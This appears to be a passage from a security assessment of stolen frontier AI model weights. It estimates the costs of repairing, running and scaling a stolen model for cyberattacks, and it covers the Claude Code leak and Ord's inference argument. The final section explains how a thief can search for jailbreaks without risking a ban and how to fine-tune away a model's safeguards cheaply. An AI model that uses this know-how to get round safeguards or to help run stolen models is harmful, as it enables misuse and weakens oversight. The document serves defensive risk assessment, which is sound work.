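| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, retrained on 50 million tokens | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | 1.5 | 48.5 |

At 1.15 bits per weight, the smaller model scored almost as well on the exam as it had before compression. The retraining alone can't explain this, because a model with random weights scored only 25.6 percent after the same retraining. But compression did more damage than the exam score suggests. The model's log loss on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which means it gave the correct next token about a third less probability on average.

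The larger model lost much more. At 1.5 bits per weight it scored 48.5 percent, below the original small model's 56.5, so a thief would have done better to download the small model for free. However, the larger model received only a twentieth as much retraining, so the results don't show that larger models lose more from compression. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress, because a 70-billion-weight model's numbers changed little under heavy compression. They did not fully test that model's abilities, though.

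Restoring the small model took about one seven-thousandth of the text used in its original training. At the same proportion, restoring a model that cost $78 million to train would take about $11,000 worth of computing. The true cost would be higher, because the thief would need machines with enough memory to train the model, which takes more than inference. Training on general text might also fail to restore skills the developer had taught with specialised exercises. Small losses in accuracy also add up in long tasks. If compression lowered a model's chance of getting each step right from 99 to 97 percent, its chance of completing 50 steps without an error would fall from 61 to 22 percent.

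### Incomplete and inconsistent copies

A copy assembled from parts that don't fit together can be much more expensive to repair. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) studies a system in which many participants train and run a model together, each holding only some of its layers. The system keeps changing the layers in matching ways, so neighbouring layers fit together only if they were saved at the same time.

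The researchers assembled a model of 1 billion weights from mismatched pieces and found that it performed about as badly as one with random weights. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it was choosing between at each step, was above 60,000. Lowering it to 20 took around 60 percent of the computing needed to train a model to that level from scratch. For a $78 million model, 60 percent would be $47 million, over 4,000 times the estimate for restoring a compressed copy. A thief with that much computing might prefer to train its own model.

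This was a simulation on a single machine, the model was tiny by frontier standards, and every layer was mismatched with its neighbours. A copy with only one mismatch might be much easier to repair. In a test of a similar defence, Brown and colleagues made one altered layer useful again with only tens of training steps, but found restoring a whole model much harder.

Neither experiment covers the simpler case of a stolen copy that lacks a few files. The developer can test that case by deleting the same files from its own copy and seeing what the rest can do. It could also test a compressed copy. Either test would give the assessor a measurement of the actual model, which is better than extrapolating from models a thousandth of its size.

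### Getting a complete copy to work

Even a thief who has every file will find a very large model difficult to run, because it has to be spread over many chips. Engineers can give each chip a few whole layers, a slice of every layer or, in a mixture-of-experts model, some of the experts. If they slice the layers or divide up the experts, the chips have to exchange results at every layer for every token, and a slow connection leaves them waiting.

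A model's arithmetic runs in small programs called kernels, written for a particular type of chip. Public software has fast kernels for common designs, but they may not work with an unusual one. Google's Gemma 2 limits extreme values in its attention calculations, a step called soft-capping. Unsloth, a small company that makes software for fine-tuning models, found that keeping this step meant giving up Flash Attention, a widely used fast kernel. Leaving out soft-capping did little harm to the version with 9 billion weights, but Unsloth considered it necessary in the version with 27 billion.

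Long conversations need memory beyond what the weights take up, because the software stores intermediate results for each earlier token to avoid reprocessing the whole text for every new one. Take a hypothetical model with 60 layers, each storing two sets of 8 × 128 numbers per token at two bytes per number. It needs 2 × 60 × 8 × 128 × 2, or about 246,000 bytes per token. A session of 200,000 tokens would need 49 gigabytes, more than half the memory of an 80-gigabyte chip. The software has to share this memory among users without mixing up or corrupting their data.

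Rounding causes errors that are harder to notice. Models mostly compute in 16-bit formats, which round numbers coarsely. One of these, bfloat16, can represent only every 32nd whole number between 4,096 and 8,192. One version of Gemma's software rounded both positions 8,190 and 8,191 in a text to 8,192, so the model could not distinguish the order of nearby words.

### Errors in open-weight releases

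Unsloth's *Fixing All Gemma Bugs* (2024) describes eight problems, including that rounding error. The two brothers who run the company worked on them for about a week after Google released the model. Some were simple. Users had to start the text with a special marker, for example, and Google's technical report contained a typo in another marker. In another case, the software used the exact version of an activation function, but Google had trained Gemma with an approximation. Han (2024) explained in *Fixing bugs in Gemma, Llama & Phi-3* that the exact version was therefore wrong for those weights.

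Later releases had problems too. Unsloth corrected the official code for running Gemma 2 in PyTorch, a common programming framework. It found that Gemma 3's internal values became infinite on older Nvidia chips whose 16-bit format can't represent very large numbers. Unsloth's *Gemma 4 Fine-tuning Guide* listed training bugs that the company had fixed. AI Productivity's *Unsloth Pushes Updated Gemma 4 GGUFs* described a bug in the memory for long conversations that required users to download the model files again.

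These cases suggest that a competent thief would probably get a fairly conventional model to produce sensible text, but the copy might perform worse than the developer's tests indicate. Several of these errors were easy to miss because Gemma kept working despite them. A thief working in secret would have less help than Gemma's users did, though two skilled people achieved a lot in a week.

Such errors are easier to find with correct answers to compare against. If the developer sells access to the stolen model, a thief with an ordinary account can send the same prompts to both copies and look for differences. A thief who takes an unreleased model has no such reference, and may be unable to tell whether a poor answer comes from the model or from a mistake in the software.

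Moving to another kind of chip adds more work. A Chinese thief might have to use Huawei's Ascend chips, which can't run kernels written for Nvidia's. The thief's engineers would have to replace the kernels and check that the results still matched. Gemma is a milder example, because Google built it on its own chips, called TPUs, and most outsiders run it on Nvidia's. Unsloth corrected errors in Gemma 2's official code and attributed them mainly to differences in how the two kinds of chip mix levels of precision. *Gemma 4 E2B + LiteRT-LM 0.10.x on Mali GPU*, a developer's account of testing Gemma 4 on a phone, also found that the main problem was a precision bug on the phone's graphics chip. The weights and code were public in both cases, so porting a stolen model without its developer's code would probably be harder.

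### Agent software and the Claude Code leak

A model produces only text (or images and sound). To act as an agent, it needs software, often called a harness or scaffold. This software gives the model a task and a list of tools, then repeatedly runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. Much of the harm people fear from a stolen model, such as automated hacking, depends on software like this.

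In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of its harness, Claude Code. Version 2.1.88 included a file that let anyone reconstruct the code, over 512,000 lines in all, according to *Inside Claude Code*. Anthropic quickly removed it, but users had already made more than 40,000 copies. The code covered the system's agent architecture, tool connections and execution logic, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The leak did not include Claude's weights, according to *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic called it a packaging mistake caused by human error.

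A thief who later stole Claude's weights could therefore already have this part of the inventory. But the leak may have helped such a thief little, because similar software was already available. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) analysed the source code of five other harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. Claude Code also works with other companies' models. *Build-and-Find* (2026) ran MiMo, a Chinese model, through it because the two used compatible message formats.

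Older software may need changes to work with a newer model. *Permission Denied* (2026) tried Claude Opus 5 with version 2.1.206 of Claude Code, but every request failed before the model could give a usable response, because the software didn't recognise the model's name. The study then switched to a newer version. A thief with the source code could probably fix such a problem fairly easily.

The published tests appear to disagree about how much the choice of harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a comparison in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68 percent of a set of programming tasks with one harness and 34 percent with another. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found that across 642 programming tasks, the harness explained only 0.3 percent of the variation in success, compared with 2.7 percent for the model and 32 percent for the task.

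Part of the explanation may be how well each harness was connected to the test. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a harness that scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection and 73.4 percent with a full one. Better models may also depend less on the harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that scores for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6 to 53.6 percent across harnesses. Scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2 to 77.6 percent, even though that range covers two models.

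A thief who connects a public harness properly may therefore lose little accuracy but pay more for computing. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one harness and 2.6 million with another. *BankerToolBench* (2026), which tested agents on investment banking work, also found that the choice of harness had a modest effect on quality and a large one on running time. A private harness built for a special purpose, such as testing the model's hacking skills, could still be much better than the public ones. If the thief took such a harness, the assessor should list it separately.

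The leak may also have weakened a defence. Lohn said the code revealed a routine Anthropic was using to poison models trained to copy its product. Competitors who know about such a routine can try to avoid it.

### How many people it takes

Nobody has published a measurement of how many engineers it takes to run a stolen frontier model. The numbers below are rough guesses based on the two-person team that corrected Gemma and the forum estimate of many person-months for an unknown architecture. They don't include whoever carried out the theft.

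| Thief | Complete set of files, same kind of chip | Weights and tokenizer only, or a different kind of chip |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 2–5 | 10–20, probably out of reach |
| AI company | 5–15 | 15–40 |
| State laboratory | 10–30 | 30–100 |

The bigger organisations need more people mainly because they would want more from the model. A criminal group might settle for one unreliable copy on rented machines. It would need one person who has run large open-weight models across many chips, and another who can rent and manage the machines without attracting attention. The first could earn a high salary legally, so the group may have more trouble finding someone willing than paying for several such people.

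A company would want a fast, dependable service, which takes specialists in kernels, networking and testing. If it already serves an open-weight model of similar size, it has these specialists and may not need to hire more. A state laboratory might have to run the model on domestic chips inside a secure building, and would want staff who can adapt it to classified work. The laboratory could borrow engineers from the country's AI companies, so counting only its own staff would underestimate its skill.

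AI coding tools reduce these numbers, perhaps by half or more when the thief has a complete set of files. They can adapt software, write kernels and investigate why two outputs differ. A thief can run capable open-weight models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 on its own machines, so it doesn't need an account with a company that might notice the work.

The tools are less helpful when the thief has no way to check the result. The forum respondent who suggested trying out activation functions said Claude seemed confident that a wrong one would obviously break the model. The respondent doubted this, and a slightly wrong one did not obviously break Gemma. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the median failed attempt used 1.6 to 2.0 times as many output tokens as the median successful one, so the agents tended to keep working on tasks they would fail. Someone has to recognise when an agent is not making progress,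 which takes some of the expertise the tool was supposed to replace. This limit will probably weaken as the tools improve, so an assessor should revisit the estimate with each new generation of tools.

The developer can replace much of this guesswork with an experiment. It can give a few engineers who have never worked on the model the same files as the thief, the same kind of chips and the AI tools the thief is likely to have, and see how far they get. If they fail, a more skilled team might still succeed. But if three of them get the model running well within a few weeks, the assessor should no longer treat lack of skill as a significant obstacle.

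## The computing power needed to run a stolen model

A thief who has the files and the engineers still needs chips. One server may be enough to run the model, but attacking thousands of targets or serving millions of customers could take a data centre. An assessor should estimate the smallest working set-up and the hardware for large-scale use separately, because a criminal group might easily run one copy but never get enough servers to run many.

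### Memory, arithmetic and reading speed

The chips that run a model have to hold all of its weights in memory:

weight memory = number of weights × bytes per weight

A weight often takes up two bytes during training, and one byte or half a byte once the developer puts the finished model into service. The chips also hold the cache of intermediate results for earlier tokens:

cache memory = bytes per token × tokens per session × number of sessions

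A session here means one continuous conversation or task. The hypothetical 60-layer model described earlier needs 49 gigabytes for a session of 200,000 tokens. Some newer designs need several times less.

The amount of arithmetic depends on the active weights, each of which takes part in one multiplication and one addition:

operations per token ≈ 2 × active weights

This leaves out part of the attention calculation, which grows with the length of the text and can become significant in long sessions.

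Chips can process text they receive in large blocks, so they read the weights once and use them for many tokens. They write new text one token at a time, and for each one they have to read the weights and the cache from memory again. The reading usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so it sets the pace:

time per step ≥ (weights read + cache read) ÷ (number of chips × reading speed of each chip)

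### Mistral Large 4 on eight chips

Developers of closed models rarely publish their models' sizes, so a worked example has to use an open-weight model. The French company Mistral released the weights of its largest model on 29 October 2026, according to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*. The model has 1.05 trillion weights, of which 52 billion are active, and can take in a million tokens at once, according to Mistral AI's *Mistral Large 4* (2026).

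At one byte per weight, the model fills 1,050 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a standard server with eight of them has 1,128. That leaves 78 gigabytes, less than ten per chip, for the cache and the software. If Large 4's cache were the same size as the hypothetical model's, only one session of 200,000 tokens would fit. Two servers have 2,256 gigabytes, which leaves about 1,200 for the cache. That would be enough for 24 such sessions.

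The thief can also compress the weights. Lautier reports in *Mistral Large 4* that a four-bit version of Large 4 takes up about 610 gigabytes, and that Mistral recommends four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 chips to run it. The formula gives only 525 gigabytes for four bits. The actual file is larger partly because such formats also store scaling factors, which return the compressed numbers to their proper range.

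Older chips can't calculate directly in this format, but they can still use the files. vLLM's *Mistral Large 3*, a guide to running Large 4's predecessor with widely used public software, says the four-bit weights also work on Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips, where they save memory but don't make the model faster. The guide warns of worse performance on texts longer than 64,000 tokens. That would matter much more to a thief using the model for long hacking tasks than to one asking short questions.

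Unsloth has compressed Large 4 further. Lautier reports that the smallest version is 233 gigabytes, which would fit on an Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory, but notes that nobody has published a measurement of how much quality the model loses. This version averages about 1.8 bits per weight, and the experiments by Brown and colleagues suggest that similar compression can leave a model worse than a smaller free one. A thief might therefore be able to run the stolen model on a desktop computer but find that it performs too poorly to justify the theft.

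### Why a small thief pays more per token

When several sessions run at once, the chips can read a weight from memory once and use it for all of them. Mixture-of-experts models benefit less from this when only a few sessions are running, because different sessions use different experts.

Each token in Large 4 uses four of 128 experts plus one that every token shares, according to news.at. The total and active counts imply that every token uses about 20 billion of the weights and that the other 1,030 billion belong to the 128 experts. If the routing component spread tokens evenly and at random, the chance that a given expert is idle would be 31 in 32 for any one token, and (31/32)ⁿ when n sessions each generate a token. At one byte per weight, the chips would then have to read 20 + 1,030 × (1 − (31/32)ⁿ) gigabytes of weights at each step.

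| Sessions writing at once | Weights read per step (GB) | Weights read per token (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 | 52 |
| 24 | 569 | 24 |
| 100 | 1,007 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1,050 | 1 |

A developer running a thousand sessions at once on one set of chips reads about a fiftieth as much data from memory per token as a thief running a single session. The developer's prices reflect that efficiency, so an assessor who relies on them will usually underestimate the costs of a thief running only a few sessions.

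The same numbers give a rough ceiling on speed. An H200 can read about 4.8 terabytes a second, so 16 can read about 77. Suppose 24 sessions are each half full, with 100,000 tokens per session in the cache. Generating one token for every session requires reading 569 gigabytes of weights and 590 of cache, which takes about 15 milliseconds, so each session can receive at most 66 tokens a second. The real speed would be lower, since the chips also exchange results at every layer.

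Published throughput figures can be far higher. NVIDIA claims that its GB200 system runs Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion weights, at more than 5 million tokens a second per megawatt, with each user receiving 40 tokens a second. If a chip and its share of the supporting equipment draw two kilowatts, a megawatt powers 500 chips, and each produces 10,000 tokens a second, compared with a ceiling of about 100 for each of the 16 H200s. Newer hardware explains part of the gap, since NVIDIA claims that the GB200 delivers up to ten times the performance of the H200. Most of the rest probably comes from serving many more users at once, with much less text in each session. A vendor's best case also depends on expert tuning that a thief may not match.

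### What one serious task uses

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published the budgets it gives AI agents in simulated cyberattacks. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, equivalent to about 75 million words, but the model writes only a small part of that text. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that the budget counts input, output and reasoning together. An agent sends the session so far back to the model every time it needs another command, so the same text is counted repeatedly.

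Suppose an agent calls the model 1,000 times. On average, each call includes 95,000 tokens of earlier text and 4,000 new ones, such as the results of the last command, and the model writes 1,000 tokens in reply. Of the 100 million tokens in total, the chips have already processed 95 million and can take the results from the cache, so only 5 million need the full arithmetic. Mistral AI charges $0.70 per million tokens of new input, $0.07 for cached input and $2.10 for output, so this run would cost about $12. If the software failed to reuse the cache, all input would be charged at the full rate and the run would cost about $71. A thief with poorly configured software could waste most of its computing power reprocessing earlier text.

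AISI's own costs are similar. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI spent about $10 on an average run and less than $60 on the most expensive one. Bowley, in *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?*, cites an AISI paper in which the best 100-million-token run by Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $80 and took about ten hours. Bowley adds that Mythos costs five times as much per token, so a run of the same length would cost about $400. These are the developer's prices, which cover its chips but also its profit and research, which a thief doesn't pay for.

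Rental prices vary with the provider, the contract and the chip, so this estimate of the thief's cost assumes $3 an hour per H200, and the cost scales in proportion to that price. Sixteen chips then cost $48 an hour. If they run 24 agents at once and each takes ten hours, as Opus 4.6 did, a run costs $20. To write a million tokens in that time, each agent needs to write 28 a second, or about 42 percent of the ceiling calculated above. It would need to write slightly faster than that to make up for time spent waiting for commands to finish. A competent team could plausibly reach that speed. The thief would pay somewhat more per run than a Mistral customer, but still far too little to deter anyone who expects to profit from breaking into a company.

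### Models of 5 and 10 trillion weights

Closed frontier models may be much larger than Large 4. The largest open-weight model compared in Tom's Hardware's *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* is Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, 104 billion of them active. The models listed there have about 3 to 6 percent of their weights active. The next table repeats the calculation for hypothetical models of 5 and 10 trillion weights. Larger models usually need more cache, so the calculation assumes twice as much per token for the 5-trillion-weight model and three times as much for the 10-trillion-weight model.

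| | Large 4 | 5 trillion weights | 10 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight memory at one byte each | 1.05 TB | 5 TB | 10 TB |
| Fewest H200s that hold it | 8 | 36 | 71 |
| Fewest H200s at four bits | 5 | 21 | 42 |
| H200s with room to work | 16 | 80 | 160 |
| Sessions of 200,000 tokens on those chips | 24 | 63 | 85 |
| Rent per ten-hour run | $20 | $38 | $56 |

The larger models would need 400 billion and 800 billion operations per token with 4 percent of their weights active, compared with 104 billion for Large 4. Memory is still the tighter limit in this example. The maximum speed falls to about 47 tokens a second per session, so a run would probably take longer than ten hours and cost more than the table shows.

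A larger model therefore increases the number of chips a thief needs more than it increases the cost of each run. A model ten times as large as Large 4 needs about ten times as many chips to run at all, and the chips must have fast connections to one another. If each chip rents for $3 an hour, 160 connected chips cost $480 an hour. Some criminal groups could afford that for a few days, but such a large order is harder to disguise than one for two servers. If a thief does get the chips, each run costs only about three times as much as with Large 4.

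### From one copy to a fleet

One loaded set of weights can serve many agents, so the number of agents a thief could run is more informative than the number of "copies" people often speak of. The table below uses the same groups of chips as before and counts only complete groups.

| Chips | Agents, Large 4 | Agents, 5 trillion weights | Agents, 10 trillion weights | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
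| 16 | 24 | None | None | $1,152 |
| 1,000 | 1,488 | 756 | 510 | $72,000 |
| 100,000 | 150,000 | 78,750 | 53,125 | $7.2 million |

With 100,000 chips, a thief running a model the size of Large 4 could make 360,000 ten-hour attempts a day. The thief would run out of worthwhile targets, or of people to choose them and handle the results, long before running out of computing power.

These numbers are probably too low for a well-organised thief. Larger groups of chips waste less memory on duplicate weights. With one set of weights, 64 H200s could hold 162 sessions of Large 4, or 2.5 per chip, compared with 1.5 in groups of 16. The thief could also shorten sessions by replacing earlier turns with a summary, as McFadyen and colleagues did in their main experiment once a session passed 130,000 tokens. With that limit, 16 chips would hold 37 sessions instead of 24, but the agent may lose details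 it needs later.

Estimates of the number of copies also depend heavily on what each copy does. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model could run "millions" of copies of it, a figure that Ord (2025) uses in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*. At NVIDIA's claimed throughput for Large 3, 100,000 newer NVIDIA chips would serve 25 million users, over 160 times the 150,000 agents in the table. A minister who hears that a thief could run a million copies should ask whether each would be answering short questions or spending ten hours attacking networks.

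### Counting the thief's chips

A criminal group would most likely rent chips or use somebody else's through stolen cloud accounts. Two servers, with 16 chips in total, are rarely hard to find, though money and the risk of exposure may limit the group. Putting the weights on rented machines gives the provider, or anyone monitoring the provider, a chance to find them. But using 16 chips would not look suspicious in itself, because many legitimate customers run open-weight models of similar size.

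If the thief is an AI company, it may already have enough chips. Lautier reports that Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Grace Blackwell chips. At the H200's rate of 1.5 sessions per chip, a cluster of that size could run 5,700 agents on a model as large as Large 4. The real number would be higher, because Grace Blackwell chips have more memory than H200s. But the company would have to give up some of the training or customer work it already uses those chips for.

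To estimate how many chips a state could use, the assessor has to add up legal purchases, domestic production, smuggled chips and chips rented abroad, then subtract those already in use. Each number is uncertain. The billions of dollars' worth of smuggled chips in Lohn's testimony give a sense of the scale. If a chip costs $40,000 with its share of the server, each billion dollars buys 25,000 chips, enough for about 37,000 agents running Large 4 or 13,000 running a model of 10 trillion weights. The price is an assumption, and smugglers probably charge more than the manufacturer, but even at twice that price, a billion dollars' worth of smuggled chips would support thousands of agents.

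A domestic chip does less work than an H200 if it has less memory, reads that memory more slowly or lacks well-tuned software. An assessor can convert domestic chips to H200 equivalents with the formulas above, using memory to find how many sessions fit and reading speed to find how fast they run. If a chip has half the memory and half the reading speed of an H200, it would take about twice as many to do the same work.

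The chips running a stolen model don't all have to be in one place. Ord (2025) points out in the earlier version of *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that inference is much easier to spread between locations than training is. A state could run its AI agents in hundreds of small groups in different buildings or countries, so intelligence agencies that watched only the largest data centres could miss the whole operation. Further training of the stolen model would be harder to spread out.

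A shortage of chips can still determine how a state uses a stolen model. Suppose a government steals a model of 10 trillion weights and has 20,000 suitable chips, but can free only 5,000 without stopping other projects. It could run 2,635 agents on 31 groups of 160 chips. That is enough to attack many foreign networks at once, or to add a few thousand round-the-clock assistants to its research laboratories. The government could not come close to offering the model to the country's population, or to closing the gap in AI research with a developer that has hundreds of thousands of chips and can run far more agents on the same model.

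### How far extra tokens help

Computing power affects the quality of a model's work as well as the quantity. AISI reports that in its cyber tests, each doubling of the tokens allowed per attempt raises the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, which tested seven models, found the same pattern with no plateau. Mythos Preview was also still improving at the 100-million-token limit.

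Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model succeeds in 40 percent of attempts when given 100 million tokens for each, and that its success rate falls by five percentage points each time that budget is halved. After three halvings, it has 12.5 million tokens per attempt and succeeds in 25 percent. A thief with a billion tokens could make ten long attempts against different targets and expect four successes, or make 80 short ones and expect 20. The short attempts are the better choice for a thief who doesn't care which targets it hits.

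Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* recommends measuring the expected cost per success for attackers who, like this one, have little money and many possible victims. The thief in the example pays $20 for a long attempt and $2.50 for a short one, which works out to $50 per success with long attempts and $10 with short ones. Even a 1 percent success rate might be profitable at $2.50 per attempt, so the assessor shouldn't dismiss a low score on the developer's tests.

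A thief with one particular target has a harder choice between one long attempt and several short ones. If the outcomes were independent, eight short attempts would succeed at least once 90 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for one long attempt. But the 25 percent success rate for short attempts could mean that the model always breaks into a quarter of targets and never into the rest, in which case repeating the attempt achieves nothing. McFadyen and colleagues found that spreading tokens across separate attempts helped least in tasks where the agent worked in a lasting environment, such as programming. Their controlled experiment left out the cyber tests, but attacking a network resembles those tasks more than it resembles answering exam questions.

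The developer's published score may not apply to the thief, who may have a different token budget. McFadyen and colleagues tested models with ten to a thousand times the usual token budgets and found large improvements in several fields, including cybersecurity and mathematics. They argue that results at high budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at low budgets indicate how accessible the capability is to others. A developer that has tested the model across the full range of budgets can find the score at the thief's likely budget. If it tested at only one modest budget, the score may be far too low for a state and too high for a poorly funded group.

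### Ord's case that inference costs reduce the value of theft

If good results take so much inference, having the weights may matter less than having the chips. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, made two versions of this argument. In February 2025, he considered a future in which the computing power used to train models stops growing at about the level of GPT-4, while the amount used to answer each request grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which he said was falling by about a factor of four per year. The thief would still have to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost of using the model on anything like the scale of the leading companies.

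The argument depends on how many tasks the thief wants to do. If training costs T, each task costs c and the thief does n tasks, then a thief who would otherwise have trained the same model saves the fraction T ÷ (T + nc) of its total cost. With training at $78 million, RAND's figure for GPT-4:

| Tasks | Inference cost per task | Total inference cost | Share of total cost that theft saves |
|---|---|---|---|
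| 100,000 | $20 | $2 million | 98% |
| 100 million | $20 | $2 billion | 4% |
| 100,000 | $2,000 | $200 million | 28% |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | $2 million | 98% |

Raising the cost per task a hundredfold makes the theft proportionally much less valuable to a thief with 100,000 tasks, but a thief with only 1,000 tasks still avoids nearly all the cost.

In the more cautious October 2025 version, Ord wrote that the shift would only "somewhat" reduce the value of securing weights, and he raised the assumed plateau to about the level of GPT-5. He added an exception for thieves who need high performance on a few tasks, such as acquiring information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons.

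Most thieves could not train an equivalent model at any price, though both versions treat that as the alternative to stealing one. Their realistic alternative is usually an open-weight model, which also needs inference, perhaps more of it. By Ord's rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in inference is worth about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute (10 to the power of 0.7). An open-weight model with a tenth of the stolen model's training compute would therefore need about 27 times as much inference to match it (10 to the power of 1/0.7). If a run on the stolen model costs $20, the equivalent run on the open-weight model would cost $540. Higher inference costs can therefore make theft more attractive compared with using an open-weight model, because the stolen model needs less inference.

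The rule is only approximate, and Ord warns against relying on it too much. He also notes that many methods of using extra inference eventually stop helping. If the free model reaches that point before it is good enough for the thief's purpose, extra inference can't substitute for the better weights. But if training stopped improving models, open-weight developers would catch up and the gap between the free and stolen models would close. The theft would then be worth little, mainly because the thief could get an equally good model for free.

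Later tests cast doubt on the assumption of a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues compared three successive models from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, using the same software, prompts and token budgets. Newer models usually achieved more at large budgets, so the improvement came at least partly from the models themselves. A thief would therefore get it along with the weights. This also supports part of Ord's argument, because a thief limited to small budgets would miss much of the improvement.

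Developers may also spend the extra inference during training, which Ord treats as a separate possibility. A developer has a model work at length on many problems, then trains a new model on the results. The new model can then do some of the same work with less inference. Ord calls the effects on governance ambiguous, but it seems fairly clear that a thief would benefit, because the stolen weights would reflect inference the developer had already run.

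### Falling inference prices

Ord's hundredfold increase would matter less if each unit of inference also became cheaper. He says the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls fourfold a year. If the cost of inference fell at the same rate, the decline would offset the increase in about 3.3 years.

The available prices are consistent with this, though they don't establish a rate. RAND's 2024 estimate works out to less than $5 per million tokens. In November 2026, Mistral AI charged $2.10 per million output tokens for a model with more than a trillion weights. At $5 per million tokens, the 100-million-token run described above would cost $500. At Mistral's prices, it would cost $71 without cache reuse and $12 with it. Much of the difference therefore comes from avoiding repeated computation, which RAND's single figure wasn't designed to capture.

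The price of using a model can also be a poor guide to the cost of running it. Mistral launched its preview at a 50 percent discount, according to Tom's Hardware. The site also lists the price of an average task in a set of standard tests. Two open-weight models available in the same month, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, had almost the same score but cost $0.13 and $2.01 per task. An assessor should measure how many tokens the stolen model uses per task and calculate the thief's cost from the chips needed to run it, rather than rely on a general price trend.

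The thief may not benefit from the whole decline in prices either, because part of it comes from newer models that do the same work with fewer active weights or fewer tokens. The thief is stuck with the model it stole, so its costs fall only as chips and software improve. NVIDIA's claimed tenfold improvement from the H200 to the GB200 would help a thief that could buy or rent the newer system, but not one that export controls had limited to older chips. Free models also become cheaper to run, including for defenders searching for the same software flaws.

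### Uses that need few copies

Ord's exception covers some of the most serious uses of a stolen model. Suppose a state wants to break into 50 particular organisations and makes 20 attempts on each with the 10-trillion-weight model. At $56 a run, the thousand attempts would cost $56,000. Using a hundred times as much inference would raise that to $5.6 million, which an intelligence service could easily afford but many criminal groups could not. Running 85 agents at a time on 160 chips, the state would finish the original thousand attempts in about five days. With the extra inference, the same chips would take more than a year, so the state would need more of them to get results before its targets improved their defences.

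Somebody seeking help with a weapon might need only a few hundred long conversations. A single server running a four-bit copy of a model the size of Large 4 would probably be enough for that, and the computing power in the thief's country would be almost irrelevant. Ord adds that if extra inference improves performance on such tasks, more models will reach the required level. That increases the general risk of misuse, but it may reduce the damage from a particular theft, because the thief might have got the same help by running a free model for longer.

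## Fine-tuning a stolen model and removing its safeguards

A thief with the files, the engineers and the chips can run the model unchanged, but some thieves will want to modify it first. A criminal group may want answers that the model refuses to give, and a weapons laboratory may want to add knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data.

### Classifiers, monitoring and bans

A stolen copy lacks, from the start, the safeguards that the developer applies when hosting the model, including any rate limits (caps on how much one customer can use). Hadley notes in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026) that a developer can also update, restrict or withdraw a model it hosts. It can't do any of these to a stolen copy.

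These safeguards were imperfect even before the theft. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that even developers' classifiers fail against jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get round a model's safeguards, and that jailbreaks take little effort to find. A thief can search for them without risking the ban that a customer would face. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one prompt in a thousand works and that the developer closes an account after 20 suspicious requests. A customer then has a 2 percent chance per account of finding a jailbreak, while a thief who tries 5,000 prompts has a 99 percent chance.

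The hosted model has the same weights as the stolen copy, so a prompt that gets past the copy's refusals will usually get past the hosted model's too, although the developer's classifiers may still block it. If the developer keeps selling the model after the theft, an assessor should count this weaker protection as part of the damage.

### The arithmetic of fine-tuning

To remove the built-in safeguards, a thief can fine-tune the model, which takes roughly this much arithmetic:

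operations ≈ 6 × active weights × training tokens

Two of the six operations run the model, and the other four compute how each weight contributed to the error and how to change it. Fine-tuning a model with 49 billion active weights, slightly fewer than Mistral Large 4 has, on 100 million tokens takes about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations. If a chip performs 3 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly 30 percent of an H200's advertised peak, the job takes about 27 chip-hours. At the $3 an hour assumed earlier, that costs about $80.

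Real runs can be less efficient than the formula predicts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens. This took about 17 hours on two H200s, or 34 chip-hours, compared with the formula's 12. An equally inefficient thief would need about 80 chip-hours instead of 27, which still costs only about $240.

Memory is a more serious obstacle. Updating all of a model's weights takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight: two for the weight, two for the gradient used to update it, and twelve for a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that steady the training. A mixture-of-experts model needs this memory for all its weights, because training may change any of the experts.

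A thief can avoid most of this by freezing the stolen weights and training a small set of add-on weights that adjust the model's output. The table assumes one add-on weight per thousand model weights, with the frozen weights stored at one byte each.

| | Large 4 (1.05 trillion weights) | 5 trillion weights | 10 trillion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory to update every weight | 16.8 TB | 80 TB | 160 TB |
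| Fewest H200s that hold it | 120 | 568 | 1,135 |
| Memory to train add-on weights | 1.07 TB | 5.08 TB | 10.16 TB |
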